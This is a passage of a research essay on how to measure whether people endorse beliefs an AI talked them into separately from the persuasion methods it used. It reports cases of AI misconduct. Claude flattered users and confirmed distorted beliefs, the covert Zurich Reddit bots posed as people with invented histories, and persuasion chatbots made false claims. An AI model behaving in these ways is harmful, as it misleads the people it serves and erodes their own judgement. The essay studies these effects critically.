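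However, the AI without evidence also persuaded people less, lowering belief by 3.8 points on average, compared with 10.9 for the standard version. More people in this group will therefore have been asked why it *failed* to persuade them, which invites complaints. This probably explains some but not all of the difference. If people whose belief fell praised the evidence as often in this group as elsewhere, the 5.2% figure would mean that only about one person in ten had lowered their rating, and they would have had to lower it by almost 40 points on average to produce the 3.8-point drop.

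So people's comments seem to reflect the method to some extent, but calling something persuasive is different from approving of it. The question was only about what was persuasive, and a participant might say that thinking about the families of 9/11 victims changed her mind without mentioning that she thought the AI had no right to bring them up.

Some of the critical comments weren't about the method either. One participant was unpersuaded "Because I have zero trust in AI", a reason that would apply to anything an AI wrote. Others whose belief hadn't fallen said they already agreed with the AI, although it had argued against them, so their ratings would reflect a mistaken idea of what it had said.

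General attitudes to AI can also make the two endorsements look more closely related than they are. *Just the Facts* combines three experiments in which participants rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale before the conversation. For each extra point of trust, the conversation lowered belief by a further 2.1 points. People who trust AI more are therefore somewhat more likely to change their minds, and presumably also more likely to speak well of the AI afterwards. Persuaded people would then give higher ratings even if nobody's opinion of the method depended on the belief.

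The method in this experiment was also unusually defensible, because the AI mostly gave people evidence against their theories and concealed little. A debriefing might have changed their opinion of the method only slightly. The same may not be true of a chatbot that uses guilt or conceals a sponsor.

### Comments after a debriefing

A few early experiments told people about the influence and then collected their reactions, though none set out to measure approval of the method. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. About two-thirds had a writing assistant that suggested sentences favouring one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote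 without an assistant.

Jakesch and colleagues later invited all participants, including those from their pilot studies, to read an explanation of the experiment and its results, with a link to a balanced overview of the pros and cons of social media. The 1,469 people who completed this debriefing took a median of 109 seconds and were paid 50 cents each. When asked for comments, 839 of them (57%) left one. The researchers describe the feedback as "exceptionally positive".

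That is encouraging, since people who felt badly wronged would probably have said so. But the researchers asked for comments on the *research*, and someone can dislike what the assistant did to her and still be glad that scientists are exposing a danger. Greater worry about biased writing assistants may even make her more grateful for the study. The paper doesn't report how many comments mentioned the assistant or objected to it.

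It also isn't clear how many of the comments came from people who had been influenced. A third of the participants in the main experiment wrote without an assistant, so the method was never used on them. Only a minority of those who had an assistant said that it inspired or changed their argument. The rest could easily assume that the average effect described in the debriefing didn't apply to them.

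*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) includes a cruder signal of what participants thought of the persuasion, because the researchers let them withdraw their data. If many people did so after learning that a chatbot had tried to sway them, researchers would have reason to worry. But we can learn very little from people leaving their data in, since this takes no effort and a participant who is angry with the chatbot may want her answers to count as evidence against it. Someone with no complaint about the chatbot might also withdraw for privacy reasons, because the choice is about consent to the research.

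### Thumbs-up and regret in real conversations

Outside experiments, the most common ratings are the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give in chatbot apps. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how users rated conversations that might leave them worse informed or less true to their own values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

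They first used AI models to check 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from a single week in December 2025 for three risks. The AI could distort someone's picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. The person could hand moral judgements over to the AI, such as whether a partner is a bad person. Or the person could let the AI make decisions or write messages that should express their own values. Severe risks were rare. The most common was distorted beliefs, found at a severe level in 0.076% of conversations.

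The thumbs-up data come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe level of any of the three risks received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average for all rated conversations. The pattern held across subject areas, so it doesn't seem to arise just because people rate conversations about relationships more warmly than those about software.

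When a conversation contained signs that the harm had actually happened, the share of thumbs-up was still above average if users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average if they appeared to have acted against their own values.

Among the 1.5 million conversations, the researchers found two groups of about 50 cases each that may explain this. People in one group had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts of their lives, with the AI's encouragement, and appeared to act on them. They ended relationships, sent confrontational messages and prepared public announcements. Some lost money or got into legal trouble. Most people in the group kept their beliefs, and Sharma and colleagues report comments such as "you've opened my eyes".

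People in the other group had sent messages that the AI had drafted or coached them to write, usually to a romantic interest, a relative or a former partner. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Their regret is close to the alienation in Christman's later account of autonomy.

People may notice when an AI has taken over their actions but not when it has taken over their beliefs, though the way the researchers found cases exaggerates this contrast. They could detect that someone had acted against their own values mainly when the person expressed regret, so people who sent an AI's message and were pleased with it would rarely have been included. For false beliefs, the signs included adopting the belief and acting on it, which requires no regret. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that selecting for regret partly explains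 the low ratings for regretted actions. An AI model also wrote the descriptions of both groups, and the researchers found that such summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations.

The regret is hard to interpret because it may be about the outcome rather than the method. Some users blamed the AI directly, and one told it "you made me do stupid things", which sounds like an objection to the method. But the messages had often led to rejection, a worse argument or the recipient blocking the sender. If a message had won back a former partner, the sender might never have asked whose words they were. The nudge studies have the same problem, with a political goal instead of a personal outcome.

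### Why one thumbs-up can't separate the belief from the method

A thumbs-up is even vaguer than a "yes" from Carol when researchers ask whether she is happy with how her view changed. If she had pressed the button at the end of the conversation, she might have meant only that the chatbot answered quickly and knew a lot about buses. Des would probably have pressed it too, and so would Anita, who was still persuaded because she hadn't yet spoken to the other traders. All three would then have left the same rating, although they later reached different verdicts.

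More ratings would give a more precise estimate of how many people were pleased, but they still wouldn't show what pleased them. Sharma and colleagues point out that each rating in their data applies to a whole conversation, and that nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

Timing is a separate problem. Carol's thumbs-up, like the ratings in the conspiracy experiments, would have come before the disclosure, and in ordinary use there is usually no debriefing. A man whose chatbot has wrongly confirmed his belief that his neighbours are spying on him sees good reason to be grateful. The company learns from his thumbs-up that he is satisfied, and he will stay satisfied as long as he doesn't discover the mistake.

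These conversations also differ from Carol's in how the belief arose. She started out mildly opposed to the charge, and an AI changed her mind. In the risky Claude conversations, Claude most often distorted beliefs by flattering users and agreeing with what they already suspected, and it rarely invented facts. Most users sought this agreement and built on it. Their high ratings may therefore reflect how much people like being agreed with more than how they feel when an AI talks them into something new.

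These results suggest that training models directly on thumbs-up ratings would reward some of the conversations that worry the researchers. In practice, companies often train a chatbot using scores from a *preference model*, a separate AI that predicts which replies people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw a chatbot into taking over someone's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The replies it chose took over the person's judgement about as often as replies picked without it. So this preference model didn't favour such replies, as users apparently did, but it didn't select against them either.

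### Changed views and public anger on Reddit

In 2025, the moderators of r/ChangeMyView revealed that researchers linked to the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments there. People use this Reddit forum to invite others to argue them out of an opinion, and they award a "delta" to any comment that succeeds. Some of the AI accounts invented personal histories, including one that claimed to be a trauma counsellor. The comments earned deltas from people who thought they were talking to another person, and many members condemned the experiment once it was revealed. Some members may have kept their new opinions while rejecting the way they got them, since the deltas and the protests came from the same community. But a delta records what someone thought before the disclosure, and much of the anger may have come from members who had never replied to an AI account. Nobody checked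 which of the people who awarded deltas also protested, or asked them afterwards whether they still held their new opinions and what they now thought of how they had come to hold them.

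## Writing separate questions for the belief and the method

Asking the Reddit users who awarded deltas about both the belief and the method would have taken only a few minutes, but the wording would have mattered. A natural-sounding question like "Are you glad the AI changed your mind?" would have revealed very little because it combines the two.

### Why "are you glad?" fails

Survey researchers call a question *double-barrelled* when it asks about two things but allows only one answer. A page from the University of Texas at Austin gives the example of asking people how much they like ice cream and hot dogs on a scale from 1 to 10. Someone who loves hot dogs and hates ice cream can't answer accurately. If she picks 5, she will seem mildly fond of both.

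The evidence that double-barrelled questions do harm is thinner than the standard advice suggests. *Don't Keep It Too Simple* calls the empirical basis for avoiding them sparse, and found that simplifying questionnaire items did not improve measurement. But Menold (2020), in *Double Barreled Questions*, ran two randomized experiments comparing double-barrelled questions with versions that kept only one of the two parts. The average answers differed between versions, and at least one of the single-part versions was more valid. People spent no more time on the double-barrelled questions, and sometimes less, which would be surprising if they were considering both parts. Menold concludes that they may answer one part and disregard the other.

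A double question probably causes little trouble when its parts nearly always go together, as in "kind and considerate". But Carol's two opinions point in opposite directions. If she answers about the parking charge and someone else answers about the chatbot, the average of their answers doesn't measure opinion of the charge or of the chatbot.

The word "changed" causes another problem. Pollsters often ask whether some event made people more or less likely to support a politician. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) found that people often answer such questions by reporting their current opinion instead of how far it moved. A resident who had always supported the charge might say she was glad the AI changed her mind, meaning only that she supports the charge. Persuasion researchers have ratings from before and after the conversation, so they can avoid this problem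 by subtracting one from the other.

### Milgram's participants were glad

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s show how little an answer of "glad" can mean. Participants believed they were giving another volunteer electric shocks. Milgram later revealed the deception and sent them a questionnaire asking how they felt about taking part.

According to the Open University, 84% of participants in Milgram's experiment were glad to have taken part and 1.3% were very sorry. Discover's *Seven Things You Didn't Know About Stanley Milgram* reports that 43% were very glad and 40% were glad, a total of 83%. The one-point difference is probably due to rounding, since The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study* puts the "very glad" group at 44%. The first two accounts agree that more than four in five people were glad, but they disagree about whether the 1.3% includes people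 who were merely sorry and whether the survey came weeks or a year later.

That figure doesn't show whether participants thought the deception was acceptable, or whether they stood by any belief they had formed. Discover adds that people who obeyed the experimenter and people who defied him gave similar answers, although they must have learned very different things about themselves. Haslam, Reicher and colleagues (2015) studied material from Milgram's archive in *'Happy to have been of service'* and argue that participants were happy because the experimenter had convinced them they were contributing to a progressive enterprise. On this reading, participants who said they were "glad" were mostly expressing approval of the cause. An article in The Psychologist cautions that participants answered well after the debriefing and that it influenced their answers.

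A debriefing about AI persuasion could bias answers in the same way. If the researchers tell Carol how important it is to understand manipulative chatbots, she may rate the chatbot more highly because she approves of the research. The debriefing should therefore describe the method, and the researchers should wait to explain why the study matters until she has finished the questionnaire.

### Describing the method before asking about it

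The draft questionnaire below is for people like Carol, who have talked to a persuasive chatbot and then learned how it worked. It begins with a description of what the chatbot did. Carol's might read:

> The chatbot had instructions to change your mind and not to tell you it was trying to. Everything it said was true. It chose examples that supported its side and left out at least one that didn't. After you mentioned a member of your family, it kept bringing up that person's situation.

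If the description said only that the chatbot "used persuasive techniques", one participant might imagine statistics and another might imagine lies, so they would be rating different methods. Calling the chatbot "manipulative" would tell participants how to judge the method before they rated it.

The card that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed some participants before the chat is a useful model. It quoted the chatbot's instructions and added, "To persuade you, the chatbot will present facts, evidence, data points, and expert opinions." Researchers studying Carol's chatbot would need to add a description of what it did in her conversation. They could write this from the transcript, or have the chatbot record its tactic before each reply, as the DISARM chatbot did.

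People also forget or misremember disclosures. By the end of the campaign experiment, 79.1% of those who had seen the card recalled that it disclosed the chatbot's intent. Among participants who had seen no label, 29.5% remembered one saying they were talking to an AI. The description should therefore stay on screen while people rate the method. A short quiz, like the compulsory one Akbulut and colleagues used in their debriefing, can check that people understood it. The quiz should include something the chatbot didn't do, such as inventing a statistic, to catch people who tick everything.

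Carol's description doesn't mention the parking charge, and neither do the questions about the method. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr introduced their questions by reminding participants that the chatbot spoke for a campaign promoting the policy. Participants who supported the policy more at the start found the campaign's approach more acceptable. According to their model, someone whose support began at 100 would rate the approach about 1.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than someone whose support began at 0. Disclosing the chatbot's intent and instructions lowered the rating by only about 0.3 points.

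The reminder may not have caused that gap, since participants knew which policy they had just discussed. Carol will also remember the parking charge without a reminder. But agreeing with a conclusion can affect how people rate the method, so a question about the method shouldn't remind them of the conclusion.

### Questions about the belief

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| How far do you support or oppose the council's plan? | 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for) |
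| Did the conversation change your view at any point, even briefly? | Yes; no; unsure |
| Knowing how this came about, I think I am right to hold this view. | 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree); unsure |
| What is your main reason for holding it? | I checked the facts; the AI's argument still convinces me; I held this view before; no particular reason; something else |
| If you learned that this reason was mistaken, how far would you support or oppose the plan? | 0 to 100 |

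The first question repeats the original rating word for word, so new wording can't explain a change in Carol's answer. The form shouldn't show her earlier numbers, because she might copy them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured each attitude with three sliders, which asked whether people supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. Using all three would make it harder for Carol to repeat her old answer from memory.

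The second question picks out people who don't think they changed their minds and need different questions.

The third question measures belief endorsement. The phrase "Knowing how this came about" asks Carol to judge the belief in light of what she has learned, without adding a second thing to rate. The word "right" is less precise, since she might mean that her view is correct or that she has good enough grounds for it. The question about reasons helps distinguish these meanings.

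The form also has to make clear what "this view" is. Anita now opposes the charge and is confident in that position, so she would answer seven. A careless researcher would count that as endorsing the view the chatbot argued for. The form should show people their latest rating next to the statement, and the researcher should decide in advance how much of the original change a person must keep for agreement to count. Half would be a reasonable threshold. Someone who went from 30 to 65 and then fell to 45 would fall below it, because she kept only 15 of the 35 points.

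The answers about reasons distinguish Carol, who checked the facts, from someone who gives the same ratings but still trusts everything the chatbot told him. "I held this view before" suits people whose support the chatbot only strengthened. "No particular reason" has to sound like an ordinary answer, or people will avoid it by inventing a reason.

If the form appears two minutes after the debriefing, nobody will have had time to check many facts, but some people will say they did because it sounds responsible. Researchers could collect the rating immediately and send the complete form a few days later. They should also include an open text box asking what people checked.

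The last question applies only to people who checked the facts or still find the AI's argument convincing. It tests whether the belief depends on the reason they gave. If Carol would drop from 65 to 35 after learning that the council's figures were wrong, most of her change of mind depends on those figures. Her answer is a prediction about herself, so it can't prove this, but it is more informative than her stated reason alone.

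### Questions about the method

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| It is acceptable for an AI to use this method when discussing public issues with people. | 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree); unsure |
| It was acceptable for the AI to use this method on me. | 1 to 7; unsure |
| Would you want an AI to use this method with you again, on another topic? | Yes; only if it told me first; no; unsure |
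| Do you object to any of these? (Tick all that apply.) | I hadn't agreed to it; it said things that weren't true; it pressured me or played on my feelings; it hid whose interests it served; it left out things I needed to know; something else; no objection |
| For each objection, what was the problem? | It was unfair to me; it made the argument less trustworthy; both; unsure |

The first two statements differ only in whom the AI is trying to persuade. Carol may think campaigners generally argue one side and still feel that this chatbot shouldn't have used her father. Someone else may think the method is too risky to use on the public but harmless to a sceptic like himself. Method endorsement is about the influence on the person answering, so the score should be based on the second statement.

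A person can tolerate a method without wanting more of it. Des might think the chatbot behaved acceptably but prefer to get his information from a newspaper. Asking about "another topic" also draws attention away from the parking charge, so people who are grateful to have been persuaded about it have less reason to say yes. The answer "Only if it told me first" identifies people whose main complaint is secrecy, and a developer could fix that without changing how the chatbot argues.

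The form should ask everyone about objections, because a participant might rate the method five out of seven overall and still dislike one part of it. The first four objections on the list cover lack of consent, falsehood, pressure and hidden interests. The fifth covers omissions, and is where Carol can record her complaint about the missing shopkeepers.

Because the follow-up separates moral objections from reliability objections, it also lets researchers check whether a person's answers are consistent. If Carol says that leaving out the shopkeepers made the argument less trustworthy but still gives the argument as her main reason for supporting the charge, her answers conflict, and the researcher should ask her to explain.

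### Would you want to have reached this view another way?

A further question combines the two judgements: "Would you want to have reached this view another way?" The possible answers are "no, this way was fine", "yes, I would rather have reached it another way", "I would rather not have reached it at all" and "unsure".

The question isolates *kept belief, rejected method*, where someone stands by her belief but would rather have reached it another way. The first two answers leave her with the same view, so liking that view gives her no direct reason to prefer either one. Her agreement is therefore less likely to bias her answer here than in an ordinary rating of the method. Someone who chooses the third answer still holds the belief but wishes she didn't, which is close to what Christman calls alienation.

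People can also answer "yes" for less serious reasons. Carol might just have preferred a two-minute leaflet to a ten-minute chat. The form should therefore include a question about what would have been better, and her "yes" should count as rejecting the method only if she also rated the method as unacceptable when used on her.

The question can't identify the opposite case, in which someone approves of the method but has dropped the belief. Anita no longer holds the view the chatbot led her to, so she can't want to have reached it differently. The form should skip the question for her and use her other answers about the method, particularly whether she would want an AI to argue with her that way again.

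Graham and Coppock use an imagined alternative for a different purpose. *Counterfactual format*, a page on Coppock's website, gives the example of asking people how confident they are in certain vaccines, then how they would have answered before the announcement of a pause. The average difference estimates the announcement's effect. *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* reports that asking people directly about change gets the direction of an effect wrong far more often than this method does. This is encouraging evidence that people can answer questions about imagined alternatives. But Carol's question needs its own tests, because it is about what she would have wanted rather than what she would have thought.

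### People who are unsure or say they never changed

The form should offer "unsure" as a separate option from four, the middle of the scale. Someone who chooses four may have thought carefully and found the method neither acceptable nor unacceptable, while someone who is unsure hasn't reached a judgement. The researchers should ask unsure participants what would help them decide, such as more detail about the method, time to check the facts or seeing how the chatbot talked to someone else. If a participant can wait, the researchers can provide this and ask again.

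Researchers also have to decide how to count her. Suppose that 10 of the 45 people who rejected the method in the earlier invented table were really unsure. An accurate report would give 55% approving, 35% rejecting and 10% unsure. Leaving out the unsure people would raise approval to 61% (55 ÷ 90), even though no more people approve of the method.

People who say their view never changed need different follow-up questions. The form can compare that answer with their ratings. If a man went from 30 to 65 but denies that the conversation changed his view, the form can display both numbers after his latest rating, with a question about what explains the difference. He may realize that he did change his mind, or he may say that he hadn't thought about the issue at first or used the slider differently the second time.

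If a participant still says that his view didn't change, he should skip the questions that ask whether he is right to hold it "knowing how this came about" and whether he could have reached it another way, because both assume that it did change. He can still rate the method. The results should list participants like him separately. Many people in the biased-autocomplete experiments didn't notice that they had been influenced, and counting them as endorsing their beliefs would record a judgement they never made.

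People whose ratings really didn't move have no change to endorse either. Their opinions of the method are worth collecting, but they may find it harmless because it didn't work on them, so combining their answers with Carol's would make the result harder to interpret.

### Which questions should come first

The repeated rating should always come immediately after the debriefing, before any other question. In experiments by Graham and Coppock, people exaggerated how much their opinion had changed substantially less when they first stated their current opinion. The finding doesn't show what happens when people rate a belief and a method, but it suggests that people are less likely to express their current opinion in answer to another question if they have already had a place to state it.

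Either of the remaining groups of questions could go next, but answering one may affect the answers to the other. If Carol has just said that she is right to support the charge, she may judge the chatbot less harshly to seem consistent. If she has just ticked "it played on my feelings", she may rate her belief lower out of annoyance.

Researchers should therefore randomly choose which group of questions each person sees first. The second group can't influence answers to the first, so comparing the two orders shows whether answering one group changes answers to the other. If 25% of people keep the belief and reject the method in one order but only 15% do in the other, the report should give both figures, because an average of 20% would hide how much the result depends on the order. The question about reaching the view another way should come last in both orders, since it mentions the view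 and the method together.

### What existing scales would miss

Researchers already have rating scales that seem to cover some of the same ground.

| Scale | Typical item | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion knowledge | "My conversation partner was trying to influence my opinion on the policy" | Whether the person noticed an attempt to persuade her | Whether she minded |
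| Perceived bias | "Unbiased" to "biased" | Whether the AI seemed one-sided | Faults she couldn't see |
| Argument quality | "Extremely weak" to "extremely strong" | How convincing the case seemed | Whether the AI should have argued that way |
| Perceived autonomy | "I felt free to make up my own mind" | Whether she felt pushed | Influence that doesn't feel like pushing |

People can recognize persuasion without resenting it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants averaged 4.77 out of 7 on persuasion knowledge but only 1.85 on feeling deceived. Those who initially supported the policy were less likely to report that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, with a predicted gap of about 1.1 points between initial support of 0 and 100. The persuasion knowledge scale would be useful before the debriefing, to record what people had already noticed. It might not distinguish Des, who approves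 of the method, from Carol, who doesn't, because both could score seven.

Ratings of bias can miss serious faults. In the first two conspiracy studies by Costello and colleagues, participants rated the AI arguing for conspiracies and the AI arguing against them about equally biased. Yet the AI arguing for conspiracies made false claims more than twice as often as the other in the first study, and about five times as often in the second. Participants may have correctly judged that both AIs argued only one side, but a researcher who used these ratings to measure approval of the method would have missed the invented evidence.

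A rating of argument quality doesn't measure whether someone endorses the belief or the method. Anita could think the chatbot argued well but find the traders more convincing. Carol could rate the argument highly and still object to the chatbot's use of her father.

Perceived autonomy measures a feeling, although it sounds closest to what the philosophers have in mind. Mele's Beth would say she felt perfectly free after the brainwashing, because none of her new values seemed foreign to her. Akbulut and colleagues list survey questions on topics such as AI literacy and attitudes to AI, but none on whether participants felt free to decide. A question about felt freedom could still help explain an objection to pressure, as long as nobody treats a high score as approval.

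### Carol fills in the form

Carol receives the form two days after the debriefing. By then she has spent an evening going through the council's figures. She rates her support for the charge at 62, so she has kept 32 of the 35 points she gained. She agrees that the conversation changed her view, and gives a six when asked whether she is right to hold it. Her main reason is that she checked the facts, and in the text box she names the council's report. She thinks her support would drop to 42 if the report's figures turned out to be wrong.

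The form happens to show her the questions about the method second. She rates using the method on people in general a four and using it on her a two. She would accept it again only if the chatbot told her first. She ticks three objections: she hadn't agreed to the method, it played on her feelings, and it left out the shopkeepers. She calls the first two unfair to her and says the third made the argument less trustworthy. She says she would rather have reached her view another way, and writes, "Tell me what you're up to, and leave Dad out of it."

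Her answers clearly show that she keeps the belief and rejects the method, whereas the original question, "Are you happy with how your view changed?", might have produced only a four. But they don't explain why, without the council's figures, she would still be at 42, 12 points above where she started. Carol may not know whether those 12 points reflect a considered view about what the town owes people like her father or a lingering effect of the chatbot's appeals to her worry about him.

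## Testing whether the answers reflect two judgements or one

Carol's form shows a clear split, but someone with a single opinion of the whole episode could produce the same pattern by answering one question carelessly. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need both answers from each person and an estimate of how noisy those answers are. They also need experiments that change the belief and the method independently.

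### What two averages can't show

In the invented table of a hundred people, 70 keep the belief and 45 reject the method. Those totals alone allow anywhere from 15 to 45 people to do both, since at most 30 of the 45 rejecters can have dropped the belief. As proportions, the limits are:

- at least the larger of 0 and 0.70 + 0.45 − 1, which is 0.15
- at most the smaller of 0.70 and 0.45, which is 0.45

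Statisticians call these limits Fréchet bounds. *Bin-CE*, a tool for planning medical trials, uses them when a trial counts patients who have either of two outcomes, such as a stroke or an acute heart problem.

The range for all dissociations is wider. Because the totals are fixed, each extra person who keeps the belief and rejects the method requires another who drops the belief and approves of the method. If 15 people are like Carol, then nobody is like Anita and 15% show a dissociation. If 45 are like Carol, then 30 are like Anita and 75% do.

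Averages close to 0 or 100% narrow the range. If 95% kept the belief and 10% rejected the method, between 5% and 10% did both. Multiplying the averages (0.70 × 0.45 = 31.5%) doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes the two judgements are unrelated, and whether they are is part of what researchers want to find out.

Comparing how far two averages move is also inconclusive. Smith and colleagues found that their warnings about manipulation lowered ratings of the chatbot's ethics by 0.85 standard deviations and people's intention to act on its advice by 0.52. They recommend treating trust, recognition of manipulation and changes in belief as separate outcomes. That is sensible, but a single attitude could produce both figures if the question about intentions were noisier, since noise spreads out the answers and shrinks any difference measured in standard deviations. A question's *reliability*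 is the share of the variation in its answers that isn't noise. For noise alone to explain the gap, the intention question's reliability would have to be 37% of the ethics question's (0.52 ÷ 0.85, squared). Noise that severe seems unlikely, though we can't rule it out from the two averages.

### How errors imitate mixed feelings

If the same people answer both questions, we can count how many gave split answers, but some of those answers may be mistakes. Suppose each person has one attitude, favourable or unfavourable, towards everything that happened. Both questions measure that attitude, and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the other. A person looks split when exactly one answer is wrong, which has a probability of 2 × 0.10 × 0.90, or 18%, even though nobody has mixed feelings.

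An error rate of about 23% would produce all 35 split cases in the table (2 × 0.226 × 0.774 = 0.35). If 73 of the hundred people had a favourable attitude, this model would also match the counts of 45 people who give both endorsements and 20 who give neither.

The model fails only on how the split cases divide. A person with a favourable attitude looks like Carol if they answer the method question in error, and like Anita if they answer the belief question in error. For someone with an unfavourable attitude, it's the other way round. If the two questions have equal error rates, both kinds of split are equally likely, so the model predicts 17.5 of each, but the table has 25 and 10.

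McNemar's test checks whether a difference that large could easily be chance. It ignores the people whose answers agree, squares the difference between the two split groups and divides by their total:

(25 − 10)² ÷ (25 + 10) = 225 ÷ 35 ≈ 6.4

If the two kinds of split were equally common in the population, a difference this large between them would occur about 1% of the time. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared versions of the test in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* and favoured this simple version and the mid-p version over the traditional exact one. The mid-p version also gives about 1% here.

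The test shows that more people endorse the belief than the method, but it doesn't show that people make two separate judgements. If 20 people agreed with Carol and 20 with Anita, the result would be zero, even though all 40 had mixed views.

Different cut-offs can also create the imbalance. Suppose a single attitude runs from 1 to 7, and researchers count a belief as endorsed from 4 upwards but a method only from 5. Everyone who scores 4 then appears to keep the belief and reject the method. Adding some error can recreate the whole invented table. If 57 people meet both cut-offs, 21 fall between them and 22 fall below both, and each answer is wrong about 14% of the time, the expected counts are 45, 25, 10 and 20.

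This could also be why the people in *Just the Facts* whose belief had fallen only slightly were more critical of the AI. Some of them may have been lukewarm about everything, and so barely counted as "persuaded" and also criticised the AI.

### Asking more than once

Researchers can estimate the error rate by asking people the same questions twice. If the error rate were 23%, 35% of people would change their answer to the belief question, the same share whose belief and method answers disagree. If only 10% changed their answer, the error rate would be about 5%, and error would explain about 10 of the 35 split answers in every 100 people.

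The retest also shows whether the same people give split answers both times. If error alone produced those answers, only about four of the 25 people who answered like Carol would give the same pair again.

A week is probably a reasonable gap before asking the same questions again. After ten minutes, people may remember what they ticked, which would make the questions look more reliable than they are. After several months, some will have changed their minds for good reasons, and a researcher could mistake those changes for noise. Asking each question in two wordings within the same session also helps, since a person who misreads one may not misread the other.

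Survey answers can be noisy. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues repeated eight studies in which people chose between options that differed in several ways, and found that much of the variation in the answers was effectively random. King (2025), in a lecture on the same work, says that adding one question to a planned survey is enough to estimate how consistently people answer. The questions on Carol's form may get more consistent answers, because rating one belief is simpler than weighing several features of two options, but researchers should measure this.

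A retest doesn't remove the problem of cut-offs, because someone whose attitude lies between them will look split every time. Researchers should check whether the results change when they move each cut-off up or down a point, and should look for stable splits in both directions. One attitude with two cut-offs can produce lasting splits in only one direction, depending on which cut-off is higher. If some people repeatedly endorse the belief and reject the method while others repeatedly do the reverse, a single attitude is a poor explanation.

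### Agreement where it should exist, and difference where it should

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) set out a more general way to check whether tests measure what their designers intend. The method requires two kinds of evidence. *Convergent validity* means that different ways of measuring the same thing agree. *Discriminant validity* means that a measure doesn't agree too closely with measures of things it is supposed to differ from.

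In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy and honesty, and the two ratings correlated at 0.74. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children's ratings probably reflected how much they liked each other more than any particular virtue, which psychologists call a *halo effect*. Similarly, Carol's two ratings could agree because she was in a good mood when she filled in the form.

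To detect this, researchers need to measure each judgement in at least two ways. For the belief, they could use Carol's rating and whether she signs a letter to the council supporting the charge. For the method, they could use her rating and whether she picks the same kind of chatbot for another topic when a more open one is available. The correlations below are invented.

| | Belief rating | Method rating | Signs the letter |
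|---|---|---|---|
| Method rating | 0.30 | | |
| Signs the letter | 0.55 | 0.15 | |
| Picks the same kind of chatbot | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The rating and the choice that measure the belief correlate at 0.55, and the two that measure the method correlate at 0.50. Both correlations are higher than those between the two ratings (0.30) and between the two choices (0.20), so what people are judging matters more than whether they answer with a rating or a choice. If the two ratings correlated at 0.80 and each correlated at only 0.30 with the matching choice, the form would mostly be measuring people's general mood.

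Discriminant validity doesn't require a correlation of zero, because two separate judgements can still be related. For example, a person who learns that the chatbot invented its figures has a good reason to think less of both the method and the belief.

Noise can also make one judgement look like two. Suppose the two ratings have a correlation of 0.60, and each has a correlation of only 0.65 with itself on a retest. The usual correction for noise divides 0.60 by 0.65, which gives a correlation of about 0.92, so the two questions would be measuring almost the same thing.

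### Changing the method and the conclusion separately

Correlations show which answers go together, but an experiment can show what changes them. The most informative experiment would vary the method and the conclusion independently. If people make two judgements, their answers about the method should depend mainly on the method used, and their answers about the belief should depend mainly on the conclusion.

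In Carol's town, researchers could randomly assign residents to one of four chatbots. Two argue for the parking charge and two argue against it. On each side, one chatbot asks permission before using what people say about their families, and the other uses it without asking. Some people will refuse permission, but the analysis should keep them in their assigned group. All four chatbots state only true facts, chosen to support their side. After the conversation, everyone reads the same description of how the chatbot chose its facts, a note on whether it had asked permission, and the same independent report, which mostly supports the charge.

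Varying permission is useful because using someone's family without asking gives people a reason to object morally but doesn't make the facts less trustworthy. If one chatbot invented statistics instead, people would have a good reason to lower both ratings, and the experiment couldn't distinguish that from a halo effect.

The belief question also needs wording that suits people who never changed their minds, such as "Knowing all this, I would be right to accept the chatbot's conclusion." Invented average answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, might look like this:

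| Chatbot | Right to accept its conclusion | Acceptable to use this method on me |
|---|---|---|
| For the charge, asks permission | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| For the charge, doesn't ask | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Against the charge, asks permission | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Against the charge, doesn't ask | 3.4 | 3.2 |

The middle two rows provide the best evidence that the answers reflect two judgements. People who met the chatbot that argued for the charge without asking permission are more willing to accept its conclusion, but less willing to accept its method, than people who met the polite chatbot that argued against the charge. If both questions measured one attitude, the group with the more favourable attitude should score higher on both. Differences in noise or cut-offs wouldn't normally reverse the order of the averages.

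A weaker result, in which permission changed the method ratings but had no detectable effect on the belief ratings, would be harder to interpret because the belief question might be less sensitive. Salvi and colleagues found a similar pattern before they debriefed participants. People who chose an eBook with a chatbot rated the experience more highly than people who used a search engine, but they weren't more confident that the book suited them. This could reflect two separate judgements, or one attitude that the second question barely detects.

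Researchers should also analyse people who began in favour of the charge separately from those who began against it. As in the nudge studies, each group might approve more of the chatbots that argue for its own side. These biases could cancel out in the average for the whole town, and the conclusion would then seem to have no effect on how people rate the method.

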